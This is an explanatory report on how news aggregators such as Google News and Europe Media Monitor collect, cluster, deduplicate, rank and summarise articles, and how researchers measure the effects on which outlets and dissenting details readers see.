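# How automated news aggregation and clustering shape what readers see across outlets

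## What news aggregators do and how their effects are measured

A news aggregator gathers articles from many outlets and presents them in one place, with or without text of its own. Google News and Apple News are commercial examples, and Europe Media Monitor, run by the European Commission's research centre, is a public one. In 2009, Europe Media Monitor took in 80,000 to 100,000 articles a day in about fifty languages, according to *An introduction to the Europe Media Monitor family of applications* (Steinberger, Pouliquen and van der Goot, 2009). Nobody could read that much, and much of it would be repetition, since outlets cover the same events and often reprint the same text. Aggregators therefore use software to group articles about the same event, pick one to show first and, increasingly, write a short text that draws on all of them. Each of these choices removes something from the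 reader's screen and may add something the reader would never have found alone.

### From publication to the screen

Suppose a tank explodes at a chemical plant outside a small city. A news agency sends out a report, and within the hour forty outlets have an article online. Thirty run the agency's text, called wire copy, and nine do some reporting of their own. Only the fortieth, the city's newspaper, has learned that an inspector warned the company about the tank a year earlier. That warning is a dissenting detail, meaning a fact, source or interpretation that appears in only a minority of the articles on an event or that contradicts the majority. Six steps determine whether a reader on the other side of the country hears about it.

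An aggregator first chooses which outlets to collect from. The staff of Europe Media Monitor picked about 2,200 news sites by hand. Google uses automated systems and a set of policies. Publishers must disclose who owns the site and who wrote the articles, and Google bars sites that misrepresent their country of origin or hide their ties to one another. Selection gives readers some protection from impostors and introduces them to outlets they had never heard of. But if the city's newspaper is not on the list, no later step can recover its report of the inspector's warning, and readers can't tell from the page that it is missing.

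Next, software sorts the articles into story clusters, which are groups of articles that appear to be about the same event. A common method turns every article into a list of numbers that represents its content, scores how alike two lists are, and joins articles that score above a cut-off called the similarity threshold. Similar text is an imperfect sign that articles cover the same event. Škvorc, Ivačič and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-time News Story Identification* that a report on a sports event in Paris reads much like one on a sports event in Berlin, while articles on a single presidential election, written from different points of view, may have little wording in common. A low threshold may put the explosion in the same cluster as last week's factory fire, while a high one may leave the city newspaper's article, which is mostly about inspections, in a cluster by itself. When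 grouping works, it helps readers by bringing together accounts that would otherwise be spread across forty sites.

The third step is removing duplicates. Outlets seldom print agency text unchanged. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how several editors could change a story before an American newspaper printed it, and how local papers cut stories to fit the space. The resulting near-duplicates, articles whose text almost matches another's, are common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) links 18.9 per cent of its sampled articles to a near-copy from another outlet, and most of these links come from agencies, shared ownership or syndication. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2017) estimates that about a third of online news content in France is original.

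Dropping twenty-nine of the thirty reprints clears the page and helps keep readers from mistaking copies of one report for independent confirmation. But near-duplicates can have different headlines, and the headline is the part that most people read. *Sampling the News Producers* (2018) gives the example of an Associated Press article whose headline had scholars describing a White House gaffe as "not helping US-China ties". Fox News ran the same article as "Chinese scholars rip White House staff after name mix up". A filter that compares only the body text would keep one of these and discard the other.

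Aggregators can also remove duplicates at the level of single statements. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) proposes an index in which a statement reported by twenty outlets takes up one row that names all twenty, so the index still records how many outlets reported it. Matching statements is harder when their meaning depends on context. "This decision was a mistake" could refer to any decision, so the design compares a comment only together with the news it comments on.

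Ranking, the fourth step, determines which event goes to the top and which article becomes the lead article, the one that readers see first or alone. Europe Media Monitor put the largest cluster first and took its title from the article nearest the cluster's centre, the most typical one. The monitoring system that Škvorc and colleagues worked on also sorted clusters by size, but chose the lead article from the outlet with the widest reach. Google identifies its top stories mainly from what publishers are writing about, then picks articles by factors such as prominence, freshness and the authority of the source. The company says its algorithms are not designed to use political leanings or commercial relationships. A language model can also rank articles. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study that needed to sort news about AI companies, instructed a model to prefer in-depth reporting over thin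 aggregation, and the New York Times over short link posts.

These rules save readers a lot of searching, and each has a sensible reason, but they do little to help readers find the inspector's warning. The most typical article, almost by definition, contains little that the others lack, and a small city's newspaper has neither reach nor prominence. Ranking by size puts events that only one outlet covers at an even greater disadvantage, and most events are of this kind: in the ten days of Slovene news that Škvorc and colleagues used for testing, 3,199 of 4,028 stories had a single article. The order of the steps also matters. If the software counts the thirty reprints before removing them, the agency's choice to cover the explosion counts thirty times in the ranking.

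Some aggregators then have a language model combine several articles into one multi-document summary. This saves the reader time and can bring together, for example, casualty figures from one outlet and road closures from another. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* that summaries may leave out qualifications, favour particular accounts or obscure disagreement. A fact that appears in only one of forty articles could easily be left out, so researchers have devised measures of how fairly a summary treats its sources. Readers can still open an article ranked at the bottom of a list, but nothing in a summary shows them that a fact is missing.

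Labelling is the sixth step. Europe Media Monitor tagged articles by place and subject so that a health official, for instance, could follow news of tuberculosis in Poland. Other services attach an outlet bias rating, a label such as left, centre or right that a rating organisation gives to a whole outlet. These labels let a reader quickly see which kinds of outlets are covering an event and which are ignoring it. But they do not describe individual articles, so the city newspaper's piece on the inspector would carry the same label as its editorials.

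### Three kinds of product

Few aggregators take all six steps, and the steps they take determine how much readers still depend on the original articles. The oldest design is a list of headlines, sometimes with pictures, that link to the outlets. Readers who want more than the headline have to leave the aggregator.

A comparison product shows a cluster of articles on one event side by side. Google's Full Coverage feature partly does this by showing everyone the same related results from a range of sources. Some sites also arrange the articles by bias rating. Readers can notice differences between outlets if they read more than one of the articles.

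Machine-written text can replace the articles altogether. The most prominent example is Google's AI Overview, an answer with links to sources that appears on some search results pages. A user who reads it and opens no links has made a zero-click search. Such answers make it harder to measure reading by clicks. On a list of links, a click is a fair sign that the user went on to read something, and the lack of one suggests that they did not. A written answer gives users information before they decide whether to click, so the lack of a click may reflect either satisfaction or disengagement, as Lee and colleagues note.

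### The filter-bubble hypothesis

The best-known worry about automated selection comes from Eli Pariser, the American activist who wrote *The Filter Bubble* (2011). In an interview, The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser defined a filter bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", created by personalised filters, and named Google News and Yahoo News among the services that tailor what people see. According to the slides of a lecture from the same year, Pariser and Kemerling's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), such filters are new in being unique to each person, invisible, and passive, meaning that nobody has to choose them. They work through a feedback loop in which a reader opens articles on one subject, the algorithm predicts more interest in it and shows more of it, and the reader's next clicks confirm the prediction.

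In testable form, the filter bubble hypothesis is that personalised selection narrows each person's information diet, the mix of topics, outlets and viewpoints they read over a period, and leaves different people with less in common. A narrow diet alone would not confirm it, because the reader may have chosen that diet. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* distinguishes filter bubbles, which algorithms create without any active choice by the reader, from echo chambers, which are closed media spaces that people may well have chosen for themselves.

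Much of what aggregators show is also the same for everyone. According to Google, the headlines section of Google News shows the same subjects to people with the same language and region, while the "For you" section varies with their settings and past activity. A page that is identical for all readers cannot put them in separate bubbles, but it can send them all to the same few outlets, a kind of narrowing that Pariser's hypothesis does not cover.

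### Measuring diversity

Whether an aggregator narrows or widens what people read depends on which kind of diversity is measured. Outlet diversity is how many outlets a reader sees and how evenly their attention is spread among them. Topic diversity applies the same measures to subjects. Viewpoint diversity is how many differing accounts or positions a reader sees. *Measuring the diversity of news content online* (2025), a paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, notes that a person may meet the same few viewpoints in many different places, so viewpoint diversity can be low even when someone reads many outlets.

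Whether an aggregator appears to increase the diversity of a reader's news can depend on whether a study counts outlets or topics. For example, a reader might open eight articles on one newspaper's website on Monday, two each on politics, health, war and sport, with one political article defending a new tax and the other attacking it. On Tuesday, the same reader might use an aggregator to open eight articles from eight outlets, six of them reprints of the same agency report about an explosion and two about a football match. The number of outlets rises from one to eight, but the number of topics falls from four to two, and the reader sees only one account of the day's main story.

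Counting alone treats an outlet that takes up nearly all of a reader's time and one that they glance at once a month as equals. The effective number corrects for this. It is the number of equally used outlets (or topics) that would give the same spread of attention as the one observed, and it comes from the Shannon entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess which outlet a randomly chosen article came from. If pᵢ is the share of attention that goes to outlet i, the entropy is

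H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and the effective number is e^H. With shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, each of the three terms happens to come to about 0.347, so H is 1.04 and the effective number is about 2.8. Equal thirds would give exactly 3. Shares of 98, 1 and 1 per cent would give 1.1, although the count of outlets is still three. Ofcom takes logarithms to base 2, which makes the entropy of the first example 1.5; raising 2 to that power gives the same 2.8.

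The Gini coefficient measures how unequal outlets' shares are. It is 0 when all outlets have equal shares and approaches 1 as a single outlet takes everything. It equals the average gap between all pairs of shares, counting each pair in both orders and each outlet against itself, divided by twice the mean share. For shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, the coefficient is 0.17, or 0.25 on the normalised scale that Lee and colleagues use, where complete concentration scores exactly 1.

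The two measures can give very different results. The Gini coefficient is 0 for both two and twenty equally used outlets, while the effective numbers are 2 and 20. The Gini coefficient also depends on which outlets the researcher includes. If a reader divides attention equally among three outlets, adding seven unread outlets to the list raises the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.7 (before normalisation) but leaves the effective number at 3.

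The effective number also depends on whose reading goes into the formula. Ofcom gives the example of an aggregator with two users, one who reads only politics and one who reads only sport. Together they cover two topics, but each has an effective number of 1. A measure that pools everyone's reading can therefore hide the narrowing that Pariser described. Anyone who opens just one article also scores 1, whatever their tastes, so Ofcom left light readers out of its calculation.

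### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers disagree about whether filter bubbles exist, partly because they look for them in different ways. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, 2024) examines how the choice of measurement affects what studies find. Studies of aggregators mainly use audits, browsing records, natural experiments and randomised experiments.

An audit tests a system from outside by recording what it shows. A program might run the same searches every hour for a month and store the links. To detect personalisation, researchers often use "sock puppets", artificial accounts with invented histories, or collect the pages that real volunteers see. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) avoided artificial accounts by studying a Reddit feed that is open to everyone. An audit can establish which outlets appeared, in what order, and for which accounts.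 The reasons are harder to determine because most audits infer an algorithm's behaviour from its output, which gives limited insight into the mechanism, as *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) observes.

Audits also need a baseline. If most of the links on a page lead to left-leaning outlets, the algorithm may favour those outlets, or they may publish more on the subject. *Search as News Curator* (Trielli and Diakopoulos, 2019) therefore compared what Google showed with a wide sample of what was available. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) cautions that results from sock puppets may not carry over to real people. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and Skurla, 2025) warns that the findings of one-off audits often hold only in the short term.

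Browsing records come from volunteers who let software log the pages they visit. Researchers use the records to work out what people read and how they probably reached it, for instance when a visit to a search engine comes just before an article. This measures actual behaviour, whereas surveys rely on people's memory. But the records have large gaps. Ofcom's contained nothing that people read offline, inside apps or in social media feeds, and people who agree to tracking may differ from those who refuse. *Improving the quality of individual-level online information tracking* (2024) treats incomplete tracking data as another imperfect proxy for exposure. The main limitation is that the records show association, not cause. If heavy users of aggregators read about fewer topics, the aggregator may have narrowed their reading, or people with narrow interests may like aggregators.

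A natural experiment can separate those explanations. It uses an event outside the researchers' control that changes conditions for one group but not for a comparable one, such as a law that leads an aggregator to close in one country. Suppose visits to news sites then fall by 12 per cent there and by 2 per cent in a similar country where the aggregator stays open. The estimated effect of the closure is the difference, a fall of 10 percentage points. This assumes that visits would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both countries, which might not be true if one of them had an election or a new paywall.

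A randomised experiment assigns people to different versions of a product by chance. Lee and colleagues analysed one at The Washington Post, where readers who searched the archive saw either the usual list of results or the same list with a machine-written answer above it. With enough readers, chance makes the groups alike in their interests, politics and habits, so a later difference between them is an effect of the product, apart from statistical noise. This is the strongest evidence of cause available, but it applies only to the product as the publisher built it. Because the answer and its links arrived together, comparing the two groups cannot by itself separate the effect of the answer from that of the links. A search tool limited to one newspaper's archive may also have different effects from one that draws on hundreds of outlets. The experiment's logs record what the page delivered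 to readers, who may have taken in much less.

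## How Google News groups articles and picks the one on top

Google does not publish the code of Google News, but it has patented a fairly detailed design. *Methods and apparatus for clustering news content* (Bharat et al., 2012) describes how software could score outlets, group their articles, rank the groups and order the articles within each group. The design dates from a 2002 application, and this version, US8225190, was granted in July 2012.

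The patent describes what its inventors designed, which may differ from what Google runs today. It also lists many alternatives and doesn't specify most of the weights. The working system has since grown. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2015) reports that Stacie Chan of the Google News team put the number of factors at over 200. Still, the patent explains each step clearly enough to show how that step would affect a particular article, and several of its ideas reappear in Google's current descriptions.

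### Scoring the outlets

The software first evaluates outlets. It gathers each outlet's recent articles, such as those from the last month, and removes the unoriginal ones. If an outlet ran the same text twice, only one copy counts. If two outlets ran nearly the same text, the earlier article becomes the "canonical" version and the later outlet gets no credit for its copy. The software then measures freshness by counting the canonical articles an outlet produces in a given number of days or by timing how soon its articles follow events. To measure quality, the inventors suggest using human judges, circulation figures, page views or the number of links to the outlet's articles.

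A weighted combination of these gives each outlet a score and a place in one of several tiers. The top tier, the "golden source level", is for outlets that carry a substantial number of canonical articles. The inventors wanted 5 to 10 per cent of all sources to reach it.

The originality test favours a small newspaper with its own reporters over a large site that relies on wire copy, but the other measures mostly favour size. A newsroom of 500 will produce more canonical articles than a newsroom of ten, and circulation, page views and links all favour outlets that are already well known. The design also allows the software to build clusters from golden sources only, which would exclude the small newspaper's article before the software had compared it with any other. Google's current definition of authoritativeness similarly favours well-known outlets, because one of the signals it lists is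 whether other prominent websites on a subject link to the content. Audits are needed to show how concentrated the results are in practice.

### Turning articles into numbers

In the patent, the list of numbers that represents an article, its vector, has one entry for every word in the collection. Plain word counts would make all articles look alike, since they all contain "the" and "said". The patent therefore suggests TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, which gives a high weight to words that are common in one article and rare elsewhere. In its usual form, the weight of word t in article d is

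w(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / n(t))

where tf(t, d) is the share of the article's words that are t, N is the number of articles in the collection, and n(t) is the number of articles that contain t.

Suppose a 200-word report on a factory closure belongs to a collection of 1,000 articles. The word "the" appears in all 1,000, and since ln(1) is 0, its weight is 0 however often the report uses it. "Factory" accounts for 6 of the 200 words and appears in 100 articles, so its weight is 0.03 × ln(10), or 0.069. The company's name accounts for 4 words but appears in only 5 articles, so its weight is higher, at 0.02 × ln(200), or 0.106. *Identifying and Clustering News Events by Content*, a 2015 project at the web analytics company Chartbeat, used a version of the formula without the logarithm, which favours rare words even more.

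A standard way to compare two vectors a and b is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

With TF-IDF weights, the result ranges from 0, when two articles share no weighted words, to 1, when they have the same words in the same proportions. The division keeps a long article from scoring higher just because it is long.

Now take three invented articles. Article A is an agency report that a company called Brightwell is closing a factory. Article D is a critical investigation of the public subsidies that Brightwell took before the closure. Article E reports job losses at a different factory, which belongs to a company called Norcott. If only four words mattered, the weights, scaled up to whole numbers, might look like this:

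| Article | Brightwell | redundancies | subsidies | Norcott |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, agency report | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D, investigation | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| E, other factory | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

For A and D, the top of the fraction is 4 × 3 = 12 and the bottom is √32 × 5 = 28.3, so the similarity is 0.42. For A and E, the top is 20 and the bottom is √32 × √61 = 44.2, so the similarity is 0.45. E, the article about the wrong factory, therefore scores as more similar to A than D does, much as a sports report from Paris resembles one from Berlin.

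The patent partly addresses this problem by giving extra weight to words in titles and opening sentences and to named entities (people, places, events and organisations). The inventors reason that outlets use the same names for an event whatever their style, opinion or location. Doubling the weights of the two company names in the example raises D's similarity to A from 0.42 to 0.74 and lowers E's from 0.45 to 0.17. The effect would be weaker in real articles, which contain hundreds of other words, but still in the right direction.

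Software that groups articles by the names in them can also make mistakes. *The Difficulties Of Fuzzy Grouping Of Related News Coverage*, a post from the GDELT Project, which monitors world news, describes a day when a major consumer news service put all its coverage of Barack Obama under one heading, although the articles were about quite different things. The post also discusses three Chinese-language articles on the launch of a payment service, Douyin Pay. Only two of them mention the rival companies Kuaishou and Bilibili, so software that relied on names would probably leave out the third.

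### Where the threshold falls

The patent suggests grouping articles by agglomerative clustering. Each article starts as its own cluster, and the software repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until no remaining pair is similar enough. *The Production of Information in an Online World* used the same method on French news and chose the stopping point by checking the results against events that people had grouped by hand.

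Two more articles complete the example. B is a reprint of the agency report, with a similarity to A of 0.95, and C is another outlet's rewrite of it, at 0.70. D and E keep their scores of 0.42 and 0.45, without the extra weight for names. If the software simply compares each article with A, the choice of threshold has these effects:

| Similarity threshold | Grouped with A | What the reader finds in the cluster |
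|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | B | The agency's text twice; the rewrite looks like a separate story |
| 0.50 | B, C | Three accounts that agree, all from one agency report |
| 0.44 | B, C, E | The same three, plus a factory in another town |
| 0.40 | B, C, D, E | The investigation, and still the wrong factory |

The Norcott article (E), which is about the wrong factory, scores higher than the investigation (D), so any threshold low enough to include the investigation also includes the Norcott article. The cluster at 0.50 looks the cleanest, and a reader has little reason to suspect that anything is missing, whereas at 0.40 anyone can see that the Norcott article doesn't belong. Designers who judge their clusters by looking for articles that don't fit will therefore tend to raise the threshold, and they are likely to lose critical or unusual coverage as a result.

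The outcome also depends on how the software compares whole clusters. If one similar pair is enough to merge two clusters, the investigation could join the rewrite's cluster, provided the two articles have enough in common. The same rule can also group dissimilar articles through a chain of similar ones. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* joined near-duplicates in this way, and 5 per cent of its groups of three or more articles contained a pair that fell below the similarity threshold and was connected only through other articles. That rate is low, but near-duplicates are easier to group than separately written articles on the same story.

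Time limits on clusters matter too, since investigations take longer than agency reports. Google News broke up its clusters after three days until May 2008, when it began keeping them for as long as the articles stayed in its index, which was 30 days (Cionca, 2008, *Keeping good news stories together*). An investigation published two weeks after the closure could then join the original reports if it was similar enough.

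The patent's software then divides each cluster into sub-clusters of closely related articles by applying a stricter test, and it applies a still stricter one to find nearly identical texts. At a threshold of 0.40, the agency report, the reprint and the rewrite would probably share a sub-cluster, while the investigation and the Norcott article would each have their own. If the investigation gets into the cluster, this division helps it considerably. The software later picks articles for display from each sub-cluster in turn, so the investigation doesn't have to compete with twenty versions of the agency report for a place on the list.

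### What disappears with the duplicates

The patent's software keeps the earliest of a set of nearly identical articles and treats the others as duplicates. Google News introduced a similar feature in August 2007. Cohen (2007), in *Original stories, from the source*, promised readers one original article, credited to its journalist, instead of 20 articles with the same text. Google also began to host reports from the Associated Press, Agence France-Presse, the UK Press Association and the Canadian Press, which had no consumer websites where Google could send readers. According to Search Engine Land's *Google News Now Hosting Wire Stories & Promises Better Variety In Results*, the improved duplicate detection also covered agencies without a hosting deal, such as Reuters.

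Readers can lose local reporting when the software discards a reprint. Suppose reprint B comes from the newspaper in the factory's town, whose reporter has added two paragraphs on how many of the workers live there and what the mayor plans to do. Because most of the text is unchanged, B can still score 0.95, and the software then discards the only local reporting in the set. Oliver reported in *Google News to publish agency stories* that pages with some material of their own would stay listed, so Google had thought of this. But the software must still distinguish reprints with additions from plain reprints, and it may treat one with two added paragraphs as plain.

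A duplicate detector that reads only the start of each article is more likely to discard local paragraphs further down. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* took the first 2,000 characters of each article, split them into overlapping runs of five words, and linked two articles if they shared an estimated 60 per cent or more of all the runs found in either. Local paragraphs after that point would not affect the score. But reading more of each article changed the overall results very little, and 98 per cent of the articles linked by their openings were also near-copies in full. Such losses are rare, but they are hard to notice because the discarded paragraphs are in an article that looks like all the others.

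Removing near-duplicate articles can also hide corrections. If a news agency reports 400 job losses and an hour later corrects the figure to 40, the two versions differ by a single number, and a rule that keeps the earliest copy keeps the mistake. Comparing names doesn't help either. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* points out that "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same entities.

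The earliest copy an aggregator finds is also not always the original. In the French data, a story took 169 minutes on average to spread from the outlet that broke it to others, but less than four minutes in a quarter of cases. An aggregator that checks some sites more often than others could easily credit the wrong outlet.

Designers can avoid most of these losses by hiding duplicates instead of deleting them. Google kept them "only a click away", according to Cohen, and users could turn the feature off. *Southern Newswires* (2025), a study of wire stories in mid-century American newspapers, keeps all versions of a story under a shared identifier so that researchers can compare the local changes. Hiding duplicates on a news page also preserves the information, though few readers are likely to open the list of copies.

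There is also a strong case that removing wire copy helps original reporting. It frees space on the page, as Cohen argued, and directs readers to whoever did the reporting. Only about a third of French online news is original, so its producers would get about a third of the audience if readers chose among the versions at random. *The Production of Information in an Online World* estimated that original content made up between 45 and 61 per cent of reading, which suggests that readers already favour it, but a filter that reliably found the original would raise that share further. Outlets that pay for agency text would lose visits to their copies of it.

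Text reworded by software is a newer problem for duplicate detection. The detector in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* found 92 per cent of reprints after the researchers had removed the agency credit, dropped the first line and cut the last 30 per cent. When three language models rewrote the same 200 articles, it found none of the rewrites. The method in Google's patent also identifies duplicates by closely matching text, so a site that published machine rewrites of agency reports would be treated as a producer of canonical articles. This would raise the site's outlet score and make every story it rewrote appear larger.

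### Why a story that one outlet has alone starts behind

Next the software ranks the clusters. The patent's most specific formula is for recency. Each canonical article counts 24 points if it is less than an hour old, 20 if it is between one and two hours old, 15 between two and four hours, 3 between four and 24 hours, and −1 after that. A cluster with two articles in the newest group, one aged two to four hours, five aged four to 24 hours and ten older ones would get 48 + 15 + 15 − 10 = 68. (The patent's own equation for this example has three articles in the newest group, which makes 92.)

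Because the points add up, a story gains from every outlet that covers it. Suppose the threshold is 0.50, the investigation forms a cluster by itself, and the closure cluster contains the agency report, the rewrite and 20 reprints, all less than an hour old. If every article counted, the closure would get 22 × 24 = 528 points and the investigation 24. Since only canonical articles count, the closure gets 48. Removing duplicates reduces its lead from 22:1 to 2:1. Other parts of the score can widen that lead, since the software may add points for the number of canonical articles, for the number of sub-clusters, which the inventors treat as a sign of diversity, and for subjects on a list of important topics such as world and national news.

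Some parts of the design can help a lone story. A cluster's score also rises with the quality of its sources, which can depend on the subject under the patent. Local news organisations are normally in a low tier in the patent, but they can move to the top tier for an event in their own area. Similarly, MTV can count as an important source on music.

Cluster size is a reasonable first guess at a story's importance. If editors at thirty outlets separately decide to cover a closure, it probably matters to many people, and much of what only one outlet reports interests few. For example, several of the single-article stories that Škvorc and colleagues found in Slovene news were about e-sports, all from one specialist site. But a major investigation also has only one article on the day it comes out, so ranking by size alone would place it no higher than an e-sports result.

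Local outlets are the most exposed when an aggregator ranks stories by how many articles cover them. *The Production of Information in an Online World* counted an event only if at least two outlets and more than ten articles covered it. Under that rule, two-thirds of the 2.5 million French articles belonged to no event. More than half of the articles from national newspapers, radio and television belonged to one, compared with 20 per cent of those from local newspapers. A lower minimum raised the share of all articles in events from 33 to 47 per cent, so the figures depend partly on the threshold. Even so, most local reporting would have little chance of ranking high if the number of articles decided the order.

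Google's current definition of prominence covers more than size. It includes whether outlets are covering a story heavily and featuring it on their own sites, whether other sources have cited the story often, and whether it contains significant original reporting. Google's *Grow your audience on Search presentation* (2025) repeats this definition. Of these factors, only original reporting could lift an exclusive before anyone else has picked it up. Citations come later and may not come at all. In the French data, excluding copies of agency text, only 3.4 per cent of articles named the competitor they had copied as the source of the information.

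### Which article becomes the lead

The patent's software sorts the articles in a cluster by adjusted age in hours, with the lowest number on top. A ten-hour-old article starts at 10. The software subtracts hours if the article comes from a golden source and adds hours if it comes from the lowest tier. It then takes the most recent article from each sub-cluster and adjusts again for the sub-cluster's size. In the patent's example, two articles both stand at 10. The one from a sub-cluster of twenty articles moves to 8, and the one from a sub-cluster of ten moves to 12.

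An optional content score favours longer articles, longer titles, titles with proper nouns, and titles that share words with the cluster's centroid (the average of its articles' vectors). It penalises generic titles such as "News Summary".

These rules favour fresh articles and help keep outdated casualty figures off the top, but they can work against the outlet that broke the story. Suppose the investigation D is ten hours old and comes from an outlet in the lowest tier, and a golden source published a rewrite of it two hours ago. If tiers are worth two hours, D stands at 12 and the rewrite at 0, before any adjustment for sub-clusters. A reader who opens the rewrite may miss much of the original reporting. When one French outlet copied from another's article, it reproduced on average only 9.4 per cent of the original's content.

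Google has worked on this problem. Chan said in 2015 that an exclusive might appear ahead of the most recent article, although the top article was often only minutes old. Another Google patent, *Systems and methods for improving the ranking of news articles*, describes counting the named entities that appear in one outlet's article but not in other outlets' articles in the same cluster. If only the investigation names the officials who approved Brightwell's subsidies, its outlet gets credit for them, even though such details would push the article down in a ranking by typicality.

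A count of new names can also be faked. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* used a similar measure to detect machine rewrites, the share of an article's names that were missing from an earlier article. The test caught 91 per cent of ordinary rewrites by one language model, but only 74 per cent when the model was told to add a few invented details. An aggregator that ranked articles higher for new names without checking them would also reward the invented ones.

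### How well newer software groups the news

Many recent systems replace TF-IDF with embeddings, which are vectors that a language model produces from the whole text. Related words, such as "layoffs" and "redundancies", then make two articles count as more similar. Two studies from 2025 measured how much this helps.

Škvorc and colleagues compared software's clusters with stories that people had checked by hand. Their main measure, adjusted mutual information, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random grouping. Among articles that shared a story with at least one other, TF-IDF scored 0.603 and the best embedding model, BGE-M3, scored 0.838. This gap may slightly overstate BGE-M3's advantage, because the hand-checked stories began as clusters produced by another embedding model. Embeddings were no better than TF-IDF at identifying articles that were alone in their story. On a test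 with equal numbers of lone and grouped articles, where guessing would get half right, TF-IDF identified 72.4 per cent correctly and BGE-M3 72.0 per cent. Adding names raised accuracy to 76.8 per cent but made the grouping of the other articles worse, so the researchers recommend using names to find the lone articles first, then grouping the rest without them.

Those scores come from software that had access to all the articles at once, whereas a news aggregator has to place each article as it arrives. When the researchers simulated this, one method scored only 0.162, and the best combination they found, which merged clusters again after each day's articles, reached 0.569. In one typical error, coverage of the photographer Darja Štravs Tisu was split among several clusters with nearly identical keywords. A different threshold could have joined them, but the researchers found that different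 stories may need different thresholds.

In *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings*, Hanley and Durumeric (2025) present a model that compares articles at three levels of detail: broad theme, topic and single event. To help the model distinguish similar events involving different names, they replaced the names in 10,000 articles and trained it to treat each altered version as only somewhat similar to the original. On a test set of news in ten languages, their method had an F1 score of 0.795 for grouping articles about the same event, compared with 0.608 for BERTopic, a widely used clustering tool, using the same embeddings. F1 combines precision (the share of the software's groupings that are right) with recall (the share of the right groupings that it finds) and is 1 when both are perfect.

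| Study | Task | Comparison | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Škvorc and colleagues | Grouping Slovene articles, all available at once | TF-IDF, 0.603 | BGE-M3, 0.838 |
| Škvorc and colleagues | Grouping articles as they arrive | DBSTREAM alone, 0.162 | With topic modelling and daily merging, 0.569 |
| Hanley and Durumeric | Same-event grouping, ten languages | BERTopic, 0.608 | Level-by-level clustering, 0.795 |

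The first two rows use adjusted mutual information and the third uses F1, so the scores are not comparable across the two studies.

On another collection of multilingual news, Hanley and Durumeric's embeddings reached an F1 of 0.84, with precision of 0.79 and recall of 0.90. Even in this good result, about a fifth of the groupings were wrong. When the researchers ran their full method on the same collection, one of the largest "stories" contained 359 articles with keywords such as "celtics", "raptors", "turnovers" and "loss", and seems to cover several basketball games rather than one.

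Work from 2026 runs into the same difficulty. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) grouped news about companies using a small embedding model and a threshold of 0.7. About a third of the 22,147 clusters mixed articles from searches for different companies. Some of these clusters may have been correct, since an article can be about two companies, but the study then required articles in a cluster to share a company, topic and period. This produced 51,978 clusters, and the study kept only the oldest article in each. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026), a study of financial news, applied such limits from the start by comparing only articles on the same stock, day and type of news, with a threshold of 0.80. It found that 55 per cent of articles were follow-ups to a story already running. In *Claim2Vec* (2026), which grouped fact-checked claims, one clustering method merged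 so many claims on broadly similar subjects that it produced far fewer clusters than it should have.

Software can also use a language model to check whether two reports describe the same event. *NTS-CoT* (2026), a system for writing news timelines, uses embeddings to find similar reports and then a language model to compare them pair by pair. The model could identify that the Brightwell investigation concerns the closure and the Norcott report does not, which no single threshold in the example could do. But it can only compare reports that the embeddings retrieve, so it would miss the investigation if they didn't retrieve it. The system also treats a larger cluster as a more prominent event, so an investigation that nobody else has followed up would still rank low.

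## Which outlets appear in Google Top Stories and Apple News

The method in Google's patent favours large outlets at several steps, but only records of what readers saw can show how much this matters in practice. Researchers have collected such records for Top Stories, a row of news articles on many Google search results pages, and for Apple News, Apple's news app. The most detailed audits cover 2017 to 2019. Evidence from 2024 and 2026 is narrower, and for Apple News it comes mostly from a campaign group.

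### Google's Top Stories box in 2017 and 2018

Trielli and Diakopoulos chose their searches from Google Trends, which lists subjects people are suddenly looking up. Each day from 30 October to 30 November 2017, they kept stories that mattered to society at large and dropped celebrity gossip and sports results. This gave them 188 different queries. A program ran each query once a minute for 24 hours, in a browser with no search history, and stored the three articles in the Top Stories box. They counted each sighting of an article as one appearance, for a total of 927,494.

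Articles from 678 outlets appeared at least once, but 20 outlets accounted for 52.1 per cent of all appearances. CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post alone accounted for 23.0 per cent. None of the top 20 was a local outlet.

Concentration varied widely between queries. For "rex tillerson", the US secretary of state then rumoured to be losing his job, 38 outlets appeared, but the New York Times and CNN accounted for three-quarters of the appearances. For "sammamish", a city in Washington state where a crime had occurred, three local outlets each had a third of the appearances. Nearly half of the 678 outlets appeared for only one query, and many of these were local, so the box brought small outlets to readers across the country when the event was local.

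A year later, Lurie and Mustafaraj (2019), in *Opening Up the Black Box*, tracked the Top Stories box for 48 political queries from 6 September to 15 November 2018, checking it up to twelve times a day. By then the box usually held ten articles, three visible without scrolling. The researchers recorded 132,553 appearances by 1,125 publishers. Eleven publishers, 1 per cent of the total, accounted for 46 per cent of the appearances.

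### Whether the largest outlets simply published more

An outlet that publishes fifty articles on a subject has more chances to appear than one that publishes two, so these figures don't prove that Google favoured large outlets.

Lurie and Mustafaraj's data cannot confirm this explanation, because the researchers counted only articles that had already reached the box. The number of different articles an outlet had there correlated almost perfectly with its number of appearances (r = 0.97), and the eleven largest publishers supplied 41 per cent of the articles. But if Google had passed over most of a small newspaper's work, both of the newspaper's counts would have been lower, and the correlation could have stayed just as high. Articles that Google picked appeared 6.5 times on average, while CNN's appeared 9.7 times and Yahoo's 3.8, so CNN had some advantage beyond the number of its articles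 in the box.

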